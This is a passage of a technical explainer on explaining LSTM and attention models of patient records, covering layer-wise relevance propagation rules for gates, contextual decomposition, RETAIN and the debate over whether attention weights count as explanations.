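R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}
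$$

The stabiliser $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero.

If a neuron has relevance 0.8 and its two inputs contribute 0.6 and −0.2, with no bias and a negligible $\epsilon$, the contributions sum to 0.4. The inputs' shares are therefore 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and −0.2/0.4 = −0.5. They receive relevances of 1.2 and −0.4, which add up to the neuron's 0.8. This follows the conservation principle that no layer creates or destroys relevance. One input can still receive more than the neuron had, because the other input's contribution has the opposite sign.

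Relevances can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 0.6 and −0.59 sum to 0.01, so the original relevance of 0.8 is split into 48 and −47.2. A stabiliser of 0.1 reduces these to 4.4 and −4.3, but then only 0.07 of the original 0.8 reaches the inputs, and the stabiliser absorbs the rest.

Biases absorb relevance too. If the neuron in the first example also has a bias of 0.1, the inputs receive 0.96 and −0.32, and the remaining 0.16 stays with the bias, which has no inputs to pass it to. Arras and colleagues leave this amount with the bias by default, but they also describe a variant that divides it equally among the inputs, which makes the total exact. The variant gives a share even to an input that contributed nothing, so an exact total does not prove that the explanation is better.

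Activation functions such as $\tanh$ have one input and one output, so there is nothing to divide, and relevance passes through them unchanged.

The backward pass usually starts from the log-odds, which are 1.39 for the example patient. On the same scale, SHAP divides 2.77, the difference from the reference risk, so the two sets of scores have different totals. LRP has no reference patient, but zero acts as an implicit baseline because each input's share is proportional to its value. If an analyst rescales age so that the average patient has the value 0, a patient of average age gets no relevance for age, whatever the weights are.

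When the inputs are embeddings, an event's score is the sum of the relevances of its embedding dimensions. A negative score means the event counted against the output being explained.

### Back through the memory

In an LSTM the pass runs backwards in time. Suppose for now that the gates receive no relevance. The procedure at the last step $T$ is then:

1. The output layer passes relevance to the hidden state $h_T$, and all of it goes on to the cell state $s_T$.
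2. The cell state is the sum of new content, $i_T \odot g_T$, and kept memory, $f_T \odot s_{T-1}$. The epsilon rule divides the relevance between them.
3. The relevance of the new content goes to the candidate $g_T$, and from there to the current event, the previous hidden state $h_{T-1}$ and the bias.
4. The relevance that reached $h_{T-1}$ joins the relevance of $s_{T-1}$, and the procedure repeats for the event before.

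In the example record, the final cell state of 1.27 consisted of 0.69 from the infarction, 0.02 from the eye examination and 0.56 from pneumonia. If this one cell carried the whole log-odds of 1.39, the candidates at the three steps would receive relevance of 0.76, 0.02 and 0.61. Part of pneumonia's 0.61 may then pass back to the infarction through $h_2$.

An old event's relevance is multiplied by every later forget gate. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* that the relevance therefore shrinks exponentially unless those gates stay close to one. They derived this for a simplified LSTM whose candidate depends only on the current event. The network's memory of the event fades by the same factor, so a low score for an old diagnosis may be faithful to the model.

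### Four rules for a gate and its signal

The epsilon rule divides sums, but a gate multiplies its signal. If the gate is 0.5 and the signal is 0.8, the product is 0.4, and neither factor contributed a separate part of it. Researchers have tried four rules:

- Signal-take-all gives the signal everything and the gate nothing.
- The proportional rule gives the gate $z_g/(z_g+z_s)$ of the relevance and the signal $z_s/(z_g+z_s)$.
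- The absolute rule does the same with absolute values.
- The equal rule gives each factor half.

Here is how each rule divides a relevance of 1, for a signal of 0.8 and for one of −0.8.

| Rule | Gate 0.5 | Signal 0.8 | Gate 0.5 | Signal −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional | 0.38 | 0.62 | −1.67 | 2.67 |
| Absolute | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

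The proportional rule divides by $z_g + z_s$, a sum that the network never computes. When the signal is negative, this sum can come close to zero, which makes the relevances extremely large. In one experiment in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, this rule needed a stabiliser of 0.2, compared with 0.001 for the others.

The argument for signal-take-all is that the gate already influences relevance through the size of the product. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, and a small product receives little relevance from the layer above. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, describe the rule as the epsilon rule with the gate treated as a fixed weight.

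A more formal argument, also in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, uses Deep Taylor decomposition. This framework approximates a neuron's relevance by a straight-line (first-order Taylor) expansion around a nearby point where the relevance is zero, and gives each input its term in the expansion. Write $a$ and $b$ for the gate and the signal before their activation functions, and model the relevance of the product as

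$$
\hat R(a, b) = c\,\sigma(a)\tanh(b)
$$

with $c$ a constant. Since $\sigma$ is never zero, the relevance can vanish only where $b = 0$. The nearest such point keeps $a$ as it is and moves only $b$. The expansion around it is

$$
\hat R(a,b) \approx \underbrace{c\,\sigma'(a)\tanh(0)\,(a-a)}_{\text{gate}\;=\;0} + \underbrace{c\,\sigma(a)\tanh'(0)\,b}_{\text{signal}}
$$

and the gate gets nothing.

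The expansion doesn't match the true product exactly, because $\tanh$ flattens out. For example, a signal of 0.8 comes from $b \approx 1.10$, so the expansion gives 0.55, while the true product is 0.40. The match would be exact if the LSTM used a linear function or a ReLU instead of $\tanh$. The argument also depends on treating zero as the natural baseline for the signal. In an LSTM that applies $\sigma$ to the signal as well as the gate, neither can reach zero, so the argument for giving the signal all the relevance no longer holds.

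### A test with known answers

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs to do arithmetic to test which rule works. Each input is a sequence of numbers in two columns. Two relevant numbers, at random positions, are in one column, and the irrelevant numbers are in the other. One task is to add the two relevant numbers, and the other is to subtract the later one from the earlier one. A correct explanation should give all the relevance to those two positions, in amounts that reflect their values.

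For each task, 50 networks with one memory cell each were trained on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps. Their predictions were then explained for 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. All the networks had a mean squared error below 0.0001, so a poor explanation could not be the result of an inaccurate model.

Besides the four LRP rules, they tested three other methods. Gradient×Input multiplies each input by the gradient of the output. Occlusion sets an input to zero and records how much the output changes. Contextual decomposition divides the hidden state between a chosen input and the rest. The table gives the correlation between each number and its relevance, and the percentage of all relevance that fell on the two positions, both averaged over the 50 networks. The ideal correlations are 1 and 1 for addition, and 1 and −1 for subtraction.

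| Method | Add: earlier number | Add: later number | Add: share | Subtract: earlier number | Subtract: later number | Subtract: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| Gradient×Input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |
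| LRP, equal | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% |
| LRP, absolute | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18% | 0.01 | −0.23 | 15% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% |

Spreading relevance evenly over 13 or 14 steps would put about 15% of it on the two positions. The proportional and absolute rules did barely better.

Sharing relevance with the gates goes wrong in a standard LSTM because a forget gate takes a share at every step. A number that entered ten steps before the end has passed through ten forget gates. Under the equal rule, each gate takes half of the relevance, so only 1/1,024 travels back along the memory to the step where the number entered. The rest goes to the gates, and from there to the inputs at the steps in between.

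Occlusion and contextual decomposition passed the addition test but failed the subtraction test. Unlike addition, subtraction depends on the order of the two numbers, so the network has to use its gates to store which came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion failed because the networks were trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers and gave erratic outputs when one was removed. SHAP also runs the network on altered inputs, so it could well have the same problem, but they didn't test it because they excluded methods that rely on sampling or training data. They suspect that contextual decomposition failed because its linear approximation is poor when gates are almost fully open or closed.

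Subtraction is the more relevant of the two tasks for health records, because simply adding up events does not require an LSTM.

Passing such a small test doesn't guarantee that signal-take-all will work on clinical LSTMs, which have dozens or hundreds of memory cells. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports that it got worse on the same tasks when the networks had more cells, possibly because such networks also store the numbers in their gates.

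Results on language are more reassuring, since they come from networks of a realistic size. Arras and colleagues also took an LSTM with a hidden layer of 60 units that rated film reviews, and deleted up to three words from each sentence it had classified correctly, starting with the words each method scored highest. They measured the resulting loss of accuracy on a scale where random deletion scores 0 and a form of occlusion, which closely resembles the test itself, scores 100. The signal-take-all rule for LRP scored 97, contextual decomposition 92 and Gradient×Input 66. The other three LRP rules scored 15 or less.

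Poerner and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural, then checked how often each explanation method gave the verb's subject the highest score. When the prediction was correct, LRP with signal-take-all picked the subject 86% of the time, compared with 73% for Gradient×Input and 27% for a random choice. DeepLIFT did about as well as LRP once they treated the LSTM's gates as weights there too.

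### Events that act only through a gate

Signal-take-all can miss an input that affects the prediction through a gate, as *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* shows with a small computer game. A player moves left and right along a line, collecting coins that earn a reward only if the player has already picked up a moneybag. An LSTM learned to predict the total reward from the sequence of moves. Signal-take-all assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, although the coins would have been worthless without it. The network had stored the moneybag pickup and used it to open the input gate for later coins. Because signal-take-all gives gates no relevance, none reached the moneybag. The equal and proportional rules both assigned relevance to the moneybag.

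Those rules worked here because the network was a simplified LSTM. It had no forget gate or output gate, so relevance could travel back along the memory without losing a portion at every step. Its candidate depended only on the current input, and its input gate depended only on the memory. The chapter suggests that such networks may be able to solve the same problems as standard LSTMs, perhaps with more memory cells, but it doesn't test them on clinical data.

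Many clinical events resemble the moneybag. An organ transplant makes a later fever much more serious, even if the transplant alone adds little to the predicted risk. If that effect passes only through a gate, signal-take-all assigns the transplant no relevance for it. A low relevance for a background condition therefore does not show whether the model ignored the condition or used it to weigh later events.

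### Contextual decomposition

*Beyond Word Importance* (2018) introduced contextual decomposition to score groups of inputs and their interactions as well as single words. The analyst chooses an event or a run of consecutive events. The method then runs the LSTM forwards and splits each hidden state into two parts, $h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$, where $\beta_t$ comes from the chosen events alone and $\gamma_t$ from everything else. With output weights $w$, the score of the chosen events is $w^\top \beta_T$, where $T$ is the final time step.

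The two parts are hard to keep separate because $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ mix them. According to *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), the method separates them at each gate with a small Shapley calculation and puts interactions between the chosen events and the rest into $\gamma$. The result is an approximation. Because interactions go into $\gamma$, the joint effect of an infarction and a pneumonia appears in neither event's own score, though it can appear in the score of the pair.

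AlSaad, Malluhi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting patient-Specific risk prediction using contextual decomposition of BiLSTMs*, applied the method to an LSTM that predicted school-age asthma from the records of 11,071 American children with early breathing problems. The LSTM reached an AUC of 0.831, compared with 0.702 for logistic regression.

They checked the explanations by planting an artificial visit with a made-up diagnosis code. The visit always received the highest score when every child with later asthma had it and no other child did, and never when it was equally common in both groups. This is a sensible check, but the visit's presence is enough to predict the outcome and its position doesn't matter. That makes the check closer to addition, which contextual decomposition handled without difficulty, than to subtraction.

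AlSaad and colleagues also compared the scores with the logistic regression's coefficients. The highest-scoring visit was among the regression's top three for 90% of the children, though a random choice would have been among them roughly a third of the time because each child had only about nine or ten visits. The regression also ignored order and predicted much worse than the LSTM, so a faithful explanation of the LSTM needn't agree with it.

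The scores for groups of visits are the more original part. For one child with 14 visits, no single visit stood out, but the first four together scored higher than any other run of visits. Those four included a congenital anomaly and an asthma diagnosis before the first birthday, followed by sleep disorders and breathing symptoms. LRP has no direct counterpart to these group scores because it gives only one score per event.

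### Therapy decisions in breast cancer

*Explaining Therapy Predictions with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Yang, Tresp and colleagues, 2018) was an early use of LRP on patient records. The patients had hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-negative metastatic breast cancer, and doctors often disagree about whether to treat this group with antihormone therapy or chemotherapy. Yang and colleagues trained the network on 1,048 patients to predict which of the two the doctors had chosen, and tested it on another 150. An LSTM processed each patient's earlier treatments, recurrences and visits, and a separate network processed 199 fixed facts about the patient and the tumour.

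They first tested their LRP code on sequences of up to 32 handwritten digits. An LSTM classified the sequences by whether they contained a zero, with 97% accuracy. The relevance scores separated the zeros from the other digits with an AUC of 0.987. In one sequence, a 6 that looked very much like a 0 received a high score, which correctly reflected the network's mistake. As with AlSaad's planted visit, though, the order of the digits did not matter.

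The therapy model reached 76% accuracy and an AUC of 0.828 on the test patients. A simpler network that was given only the average of each patient's events reached an AUC of 0.806, so the order of events added little. A clinician who re-evaluated 69 of the cases agreed with the original decision in 75% of them, and the model's predictions matched the original decision in 81%.

Clinicians then looked at ranked lists of the features that LRP most often marked as relevant. For chemotherapy, the list contained invasive tumours, young age and metastases in the lungs and liver. For antihormone therapy, it contained a positive oestrogen receptor and old age. Most of these features fit the treatment guidelines, but the second-ranked event for chemotherapy was a complete remission of metastases, which Yang and colleagues read as a hint of progressing cancer. Readers could probably find similar clinical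 interpretations for many wrong explanations, so the agreement with guidelines supports the plausibility of the scores more than their faithfulness.

The sequence mattered little in the individual cases. For one patient, the model predicted antihormone therapy with a probability of 0.754. Bone metastasis, one of the fixed facts about her, had a relevance of 0.728, while the highest-scored entries in her event history, a curative radiotherapy and an operation, had 0.061 each.

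Yang and colleagues also ran into the implicit zero when they mixed numerical inputs, such as age, with yes-or-no features. The relevances became much harder to interpret, even after they normalised the numbers. They solved this by dividing the numerical values into groups, for example three age groups of almost equal size. This problem does not arise when every event in a record is a token.

### Cost and coding effort

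The cost of each method is easiest to compare in LSTM steps, where one step processes one event forwards or backwards. For one patient with 300 events, the approximate counts are:

| Method | LSTM steps |
|---|---|
| LRP | 600 |
| DeepSHAP, 100 background records | 60,000 |
| Occlusion or contextual decomposition, one event at a time | 90,000 |
| TimeSHAP, 32,000 subsets | 9.6 million |
| KernelSHAP, 32,000 subsets and 300 background records | 2.9 billion |

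LRP also gives the same answer every time, whereas sampled SHAP values vary between runs.

SHAP is easier to code than LRP. The same few lines of KernelSHAP work for an LSTM, a transformer or boosted trees. LRP needs access to the weights and a rule for every kind of layer. Software libraries often run an LSTM as a single block that hides the gates, so an analyst may have to write out the LSTM's equations by hand before applying LRP.

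Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) reduced this effort by showing, in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, that LRP is equivalent to Gradient×Input on a slightly modified network. The analyst marks certain quantities as constants, which changes the gradients but not the predictions, and the software's ordinary gradient calculation then produces the relevances. On transformers, this ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a specialised LRP toolbox. The same method should work for an LSTM, where marking the gates as constants gives the signal-take-all rule.

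*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the basic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that the software records when it runs any network, so nobody has to write rules for each new architecture. Each operation passes relevance back only after receiving it from every operation that used its result. The choice of rule still matters. For an addition, this method splits relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, which removes the negative sign that marks an opposing input. Contributions of 0.6 and −0.2 to a neuron with relevance 0.8 receive 0.6 and 0.2, whereas the epsilon rule gives them 1.2 and −0.4.

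### The same choice in attention layers

The same problem arises in transformers, although they have no gates. An attention layer multiplies a vector for each event, called its value, by an attention weight and adds up the results, so LRP has to divide relevance between the weight and the value.

In 2022, Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed holding the attention weights constant, which amounts to the signal-take-all rule. AttnLRP, a 2024 method by Reduan Achtibat and colleagues, instead uses the equal rule, which gives half the relevance to the attention weight. It passes that half back through the softmax, the function that makes the weights sum to one, to the comparisons between events that determine the weights. An event that only redirects attention to another event can therefore get credit under AttnLRP, but it gets none if the weights are held constant.

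The equal rule has its own drawback, because the relevances it assigns can depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the output by 24.

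They also compared both methods with the effect of masking one word at a time in BERT, a transformer for text. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for constant weights and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Masking single words is an imperfect standard, as the failure of occlusion on subtraction suggests.

Tests against known answers don't show which rule is best either. Arras and colleagues repeated the search for a verb's subject with several language models. They scored each method by the average of one divided by the subject's rank, so 1 means the subject always came first. On a small Llama 3 model, AttnLRP scored 0.81 and constant weights 0.53. On a small GPT-2 model, constant weights scored higher, at 0.71 to AttnLRP's 0.63. They couldn't explain the difference, so a hospital can't safely choose a rule because it scored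 best on another model.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2023) used LRP to explain a clinical transformer in *XAI for In-hospital Mortality Prediction via Multimodal ICU Data*. The model predicted deaths in intensive care from the first 24 hours of hourly events, clinical notes and bedside monitor signals, and 4,729 stays had all three. They chose a form of LRP partly because they considered SHAP to require too much computation for a network of this size. One backward pass scored the inputs from all three sources on a common scale, so a doctor could compare a phrase in a nurse's note with a drop in blood pressure.

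## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

An attention layer gives every step of a record a weight while it computes the prediction, so reading the weights takes no extra computation. As Jain and Wallace noted in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), researchers often present the most heavily weighted inputs as the ones responsible for the output. In an LSTM, this interpretation is weak because the weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a step raised or lowered the prediction, and because each weight applies to a step rather than an event.

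### How the weights arise

Without attention, an LSTM's output layer receives only the last hidden state, $h_T$. With attention, it receives a weighted average of all the hidden states. Dot-product attention first gives each step a raw score $e_t$ by comparing its hidden state with a query $q$, a list of numbers that may be learned or may be the last hidden state itself. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

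$$
e_t = \frac{h_t^\top q}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad
\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}\exp(e_k)}, \qquad
c = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t h_t, \qquad
\hat y = \sigma(w^\top c + b)
$$

Here $m$ is the length of the hidden state, and some versions leave out the division by $\sqrt m$. A common alternative, additive attention, replaces the first formula with $e_t = v^\top\tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q)$, where $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned.

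If three steps have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. The only event in a one-event record always gets a weight of 1, however little it affects the prediction, while the average weight in a record of 300 events is 1/300. This makes it risky to average weights over patients with short and long histories.

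Self-attention compares the events with one another. Each event's vector produces a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of three tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$. With $d$ as the length of a key,

$$
A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad O = AV
$$

Row $i$ of $A$ holds event $i$'s weights on all the events, and each row sums to one, so three events have nine weights instead of three. A transformer has several layers, each with several heads, and each head produces its own table of weights. Many classifiers add an artificial token whose final vector feeds the output layer. An analyst can read one weight per event from that token's row, but must still choose a layer and a way to combine the heads. In the artificial records of Cheong and colleagues, self-attention found the known drivers far more often than dot-product attention, though less often than SHAP or LRP.

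### Weights have no sign

Attention weights come from a softmax and are never negative, so an event that lowers the predicted risk can still have a large weight. Suppose a patient's record contains a diuretic prescription, pneumonia and an eye examination, with the attention weights from the example. The log-odds are $\sum_t \alpha_t\,(w^\top h_t) + b$, so step $t$ adds $\alpha_t\,(w^\top h_t)$. The values of $w^\top h_t$ here are invented.

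| Step | Weight $\alpha_t$ | $w^\top h_t$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diuretic prescription | 0.67 | −1.0 | −0.67 |
| Pneumonia | 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Eye examination | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The diuretic is the main reason the predicted risk is not higher, but a reader would probably take it as the main reason for concern because it comes first in a chart of the weights. The weights depend on $q$, and whether the diuretic raises or lowers the risk depends on $w$, so the same three weights could occur with a diuretic that raised the risk.

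Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They removed the input with the largest attention weight and checked whether the network became less confident in its prediction, as it should if that input supported the prediction. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an input. The network became more confident in 31% of cases for Yelp reviews, 28% for news articles and 40% for questions about images. Their networks included LSTMs, but none of the data were clinical.

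### A weight on a step is not a weight on its event

The second weakness is that the LSTM's memory at each step can include information from earlier events. In the three-event record of infarction, eye examination and pneumonia, the example cell had a value of 0.79 after the eye examination, of which 0.77 came from the infarction and only 0.02 from the examination. If attention puts most of its weight on the second step, a chart of the weights highlights the eye examination, even though almost all of the cell's value came from the infarction.

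Many networks are bidirectional, meaning a second LSTM reads the record backwards and the network joins the two hidden states at each step. Each joined state can then carry information from later events as well as earlier ones.

Mixing also makes the states more similar. According to Liu and colleagues, Mohankumar and colleagues identified this similarity in 2020 as a reason attention fails to explain LSTMs. If each of three states would give log-odds of about 1.4 on its own, any set of weights also gives about 1.4, so the weights explain nothing about the prediction.

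### RETAIN keeps the memory out of the sum

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed a network for health records that avoids the mixing. It uses recurrent networks only to calculate weights, and applies those weights to vectors that contain nothing but the codes of one visit. A prediction takes four steps:

1. For each visit $j$, add up the embeddings of its codes: $v_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$, where $x_j$ has a 1 for every code in the visit and a 0 elsewhere.
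2. Run a recurrent network over the visits from the latest to the earliest, and use softmax to turn its outputs into one weight $\alpha_j$ per visit.
3. Run a second recurrent network in the same direction to produce a list $\beta_j$ for each visit, with one number between −1 and 1 for every entry of $v_j$.
4. Add up the weighted visits, $c = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\beta_j \odot v_j$, and pass $c$ to the output layer.

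Choi and colleagues compare the reverse order to the way a doctor works back from the present through a patient's notes. Reading backwards also lets the first visit's raw score change as new visits arrive, whereas networks that read forwards would give that visit the same raw score at every prediction date.

Every operation after the weights is a sum or a product, so the log-odds split exactly into one contribution per code, plus the constant $b$. For a single outcome with output weights $w$, the contribution of code $k$ at visit $j$ is

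$$
\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\; w^\top\!\big(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\; x_{j,k}
$$

where $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the embedding of that code. This differs from the raw weight in two ways: it has a sign, and it separates codes from the same visit. Suppose a visit with $\alpha_j = 0.6$ contains heart valve disease and an anticoagulant, and the middle factor is 1.5 for the first code and −0.8 for the second. Their contributions are 0.9 and −0.48. The raw weight of 0.6 shows only that the visit counted for a lot.

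Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on primary-care patients of Sutter Health, a Californian health system. They compared 3,884 patients who later developed heart failure with 28,903 who did not, using 18 months of codes for each patient. RETAIN and an ordinary recurrent network both reached an AUC of 0.87, while logistic regression on code counts reached 0.79. RETAIN's more readable design therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy on this task.

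Choi and colleagues illustrated the contributions with one patient, who had a series of skin problems followed by a heart rhythm disorder, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. The network predicted a risk of 24.7%, to which the skin codes contributed little and the heart codes a lot. When the same visits were fed in in reverse order, the predicted risk fell to 9.0%. Only the order had changed, so this is good evidence that the network uses the order of visits. Adding two kinds of drug for the rhythm disorder to the original record lowered the predicted risk from 24.7% to 21.7%, and the drugs received negative contributions. Choi and colleagues suggest that proper medication can reduce the patient's risk, but a drug code can lower the predicted risk without the drug preventing any disease.

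The formula also holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, although removing a code would change them. If an organ transplant is followed years later by a fever, RETAIN's backward-running networks process the fever first. The fever can therefore change the transplant's $\beta$, but the transplant can change only the fever's $\alpha$, through the softmax total. As a result, the joint effect of the two events appears mostly in the transplant's contribution. LRP similarly treats an LSTM's gates as fixed weights, but with the signal-take-all rule it would tend to assign the joint effect to the fever.

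### Jain and Wallace's case against attention

Unlike RETAIN, most networks apply attention to hidden states that mix information from several inputs. Jain and Wallace tested this design using bidirectional LSTMs on a range of text tasks, two of them clinical. One task was to determine from an intensive-care discharge summary whether the patient's record carried a diabetes code, and the other was to distinguish chronic from acute anaemia. The summaries were long, averaging 1,858 tokens for the diabetes task and 2,188 for the anaemia task, but they were free text rather than sequences of coded events.

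"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) starts from the premise that if attention explains predictions, its weights should agree with other measures of importance. The paper compares the weights with gradients and with the change in output when one word is left out. It measures agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For the clinical tasks, $\tau$ between attention and gradients was between 0.38 and 0.47, which means the two methods put roughly 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. On a task that separated hockey posts from baseball posts, $\tau$ was only about 0.1.

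Jain and Wallace accept that a low $\tau$ may partly reflect noise in the ranking of hundreds of irrelevant words. But they also ran the comparison on a simpler, non-recurrent network that processes each word separately, and $\tau$ rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. Both networks were given the same long documents, with the same irrelevant words, so the difference is strong evidence that much of the disagreement comes from the recurrent network's hidden states mixing information from different words.

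Their second argument was that a different set of weights should give a different prediction. They kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights, first by shuffling them 100 times for each text. For one negative film review, the network had put much of its attention on the word "waste", yet shuffling typically moved the output by only 0.006. They then searched for the most different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged:

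$$
\max_{\alpha'}\; \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\hat y(\alpha') - \hat y(\alpha)| \le 0.01
$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put weight on none of the same words. The search often found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to that maximum. For the film review, the new weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the output stayed at 0.01.

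Patients with diabetes were an exception. Moving attention away from a few key words in their summaries changed the prediction a great deal, as expected if the prediction depended on those words. For patients without the diagnosis, very different weights gave the same prediction, which makes sense because the absence of diabetes isn't tied to particular words in the text. Hospitals should be especially cautious about attention charts for low-risk predictions.

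### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They argued that a network learns its attention layer together with its other layers, so the weights a researcher substitutes for one text at a time may be weights that no trained network would produce. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second one doesn't make the first false.

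They first checked whether the networks needed attention by giving every step the same weight. This made almost no difference on two news tasks, and they dropped those tasks, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the clinical tasks, it lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a network finds with the share of its positive calls that are right.

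Next they asked whether the learned weights contain information useful outside the LSTM. They gave different sets of fixed weights to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours.

| Network and weights | F1, diabetes | F1, anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Word-by-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
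| Word-by-word network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights must contain information about which words matter for the task.

The adversary in the last row is a second LSTM that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to copy the first one's predictions while using different attention. Its training objective, which it minimises, is

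$$
\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)
$$

TVD is the difference between the two networks' predicted probabilities, KL is another measure of distance between sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method produces one network whose attention has to work for every text. For diabetes, such a network kept an F1 of 0.775 while its attention weights had an average JSD of 0.41 from the original weights. At a JSD of 0.65, the F1 fell to 0.69. Alternative weights that predict well therefore exist, but they differ less from the original weights than the earlier search suggested.

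For diabetes, the adversary's weights were also much less useful to the simple network than the original weights, but for anaemia they were just as useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data, in which a few words identify most positive cases and a trained adversary can shift little attention away from them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight copies of the original network that differed only in their random starting values. For patients without diabetes, the copies' attention weights already varied widely. The two researchers took this to mean that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights were less remarkable than they looked. The variation also counts against using attention to explain individual cases, because weights that change with the random seed are a poor basis for a statement about one patient.

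### What the two papers establish

Jain and Wallace showed that, with the hidden states fixed, many predictions hardly depend on how the attention weights are distributed. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection doesn't refute this result. If shuffling the weights leaves a patient's predicted risk unchanged, the highlighted step was not needed for that prediction, even if no trained network would produce the shuffled weights.

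The trained adversary is weaker evidence against faithfulness, because two networks can reach the same predictions from different events, and each could have attention weights that describe it correctly. The adversary does show that a network doesn't need one particular pattern of attention to predict well. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation cautious.

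Their word-by-word test supports using attention weights to find words that are informative about the outcome in general, which might help someone exploring a dataset. The test does not show that the LSTM relied on those words for a given patient.

Later work narrowed the dispute. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training failed to produce different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. It did work for classification, which includes predicting a death or a readmission.

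### Attention compared with a regression in intensive care

Gandin, Scagnetto and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability of time-series deep learning models*, viewed attention more favourably, using clinical measurements from 10,616 intensive-care patients with cardiovascular disease. The network received 48 variables for each of the first ten hours, and 6.6% of the patients died within the next seven days.

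Gandin and colleagues placed the attention layer before the LSTM, so each weight applies to a single measurement rather than to a hidden state that mixes several. At hour $t$, the layer calculates $a_t = \mathrm{softmax}(x_t W_t)$ and multiplies each of the 48 inputs by its weight. The weights sum to one over the variables within each hour. In an earlier design by Kaji and colleagues, the weights for each variable sum to one over time, which shows when a variable mattered but does not rank the variables overall.

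To rank the variables globally, they averaged each variable's attention weights over the ten hours for each patient, then took the median across patients. The top ten included two drugs that raise blood pressure, two markers of kidney function, age, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation, all clinically reasonable. They then compared the weights with the coefficients of a penalised logistic regression, an interpretable model. The correlation across the 48 variables was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.76).

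A correlation of 0.61 is moderate agreement, corresponding to about 37% shared variance. It is also agreement between two different models, an LSTM with an AUC of 0.790 and a regression with an AUC of 0.779. Their similar AUCs mean they may well have relied on similar variables, but the comparison does not test which variables the LSTM used. AlSaad and colleagues' comparison of contextual decomposition with a regression has the same limitation.

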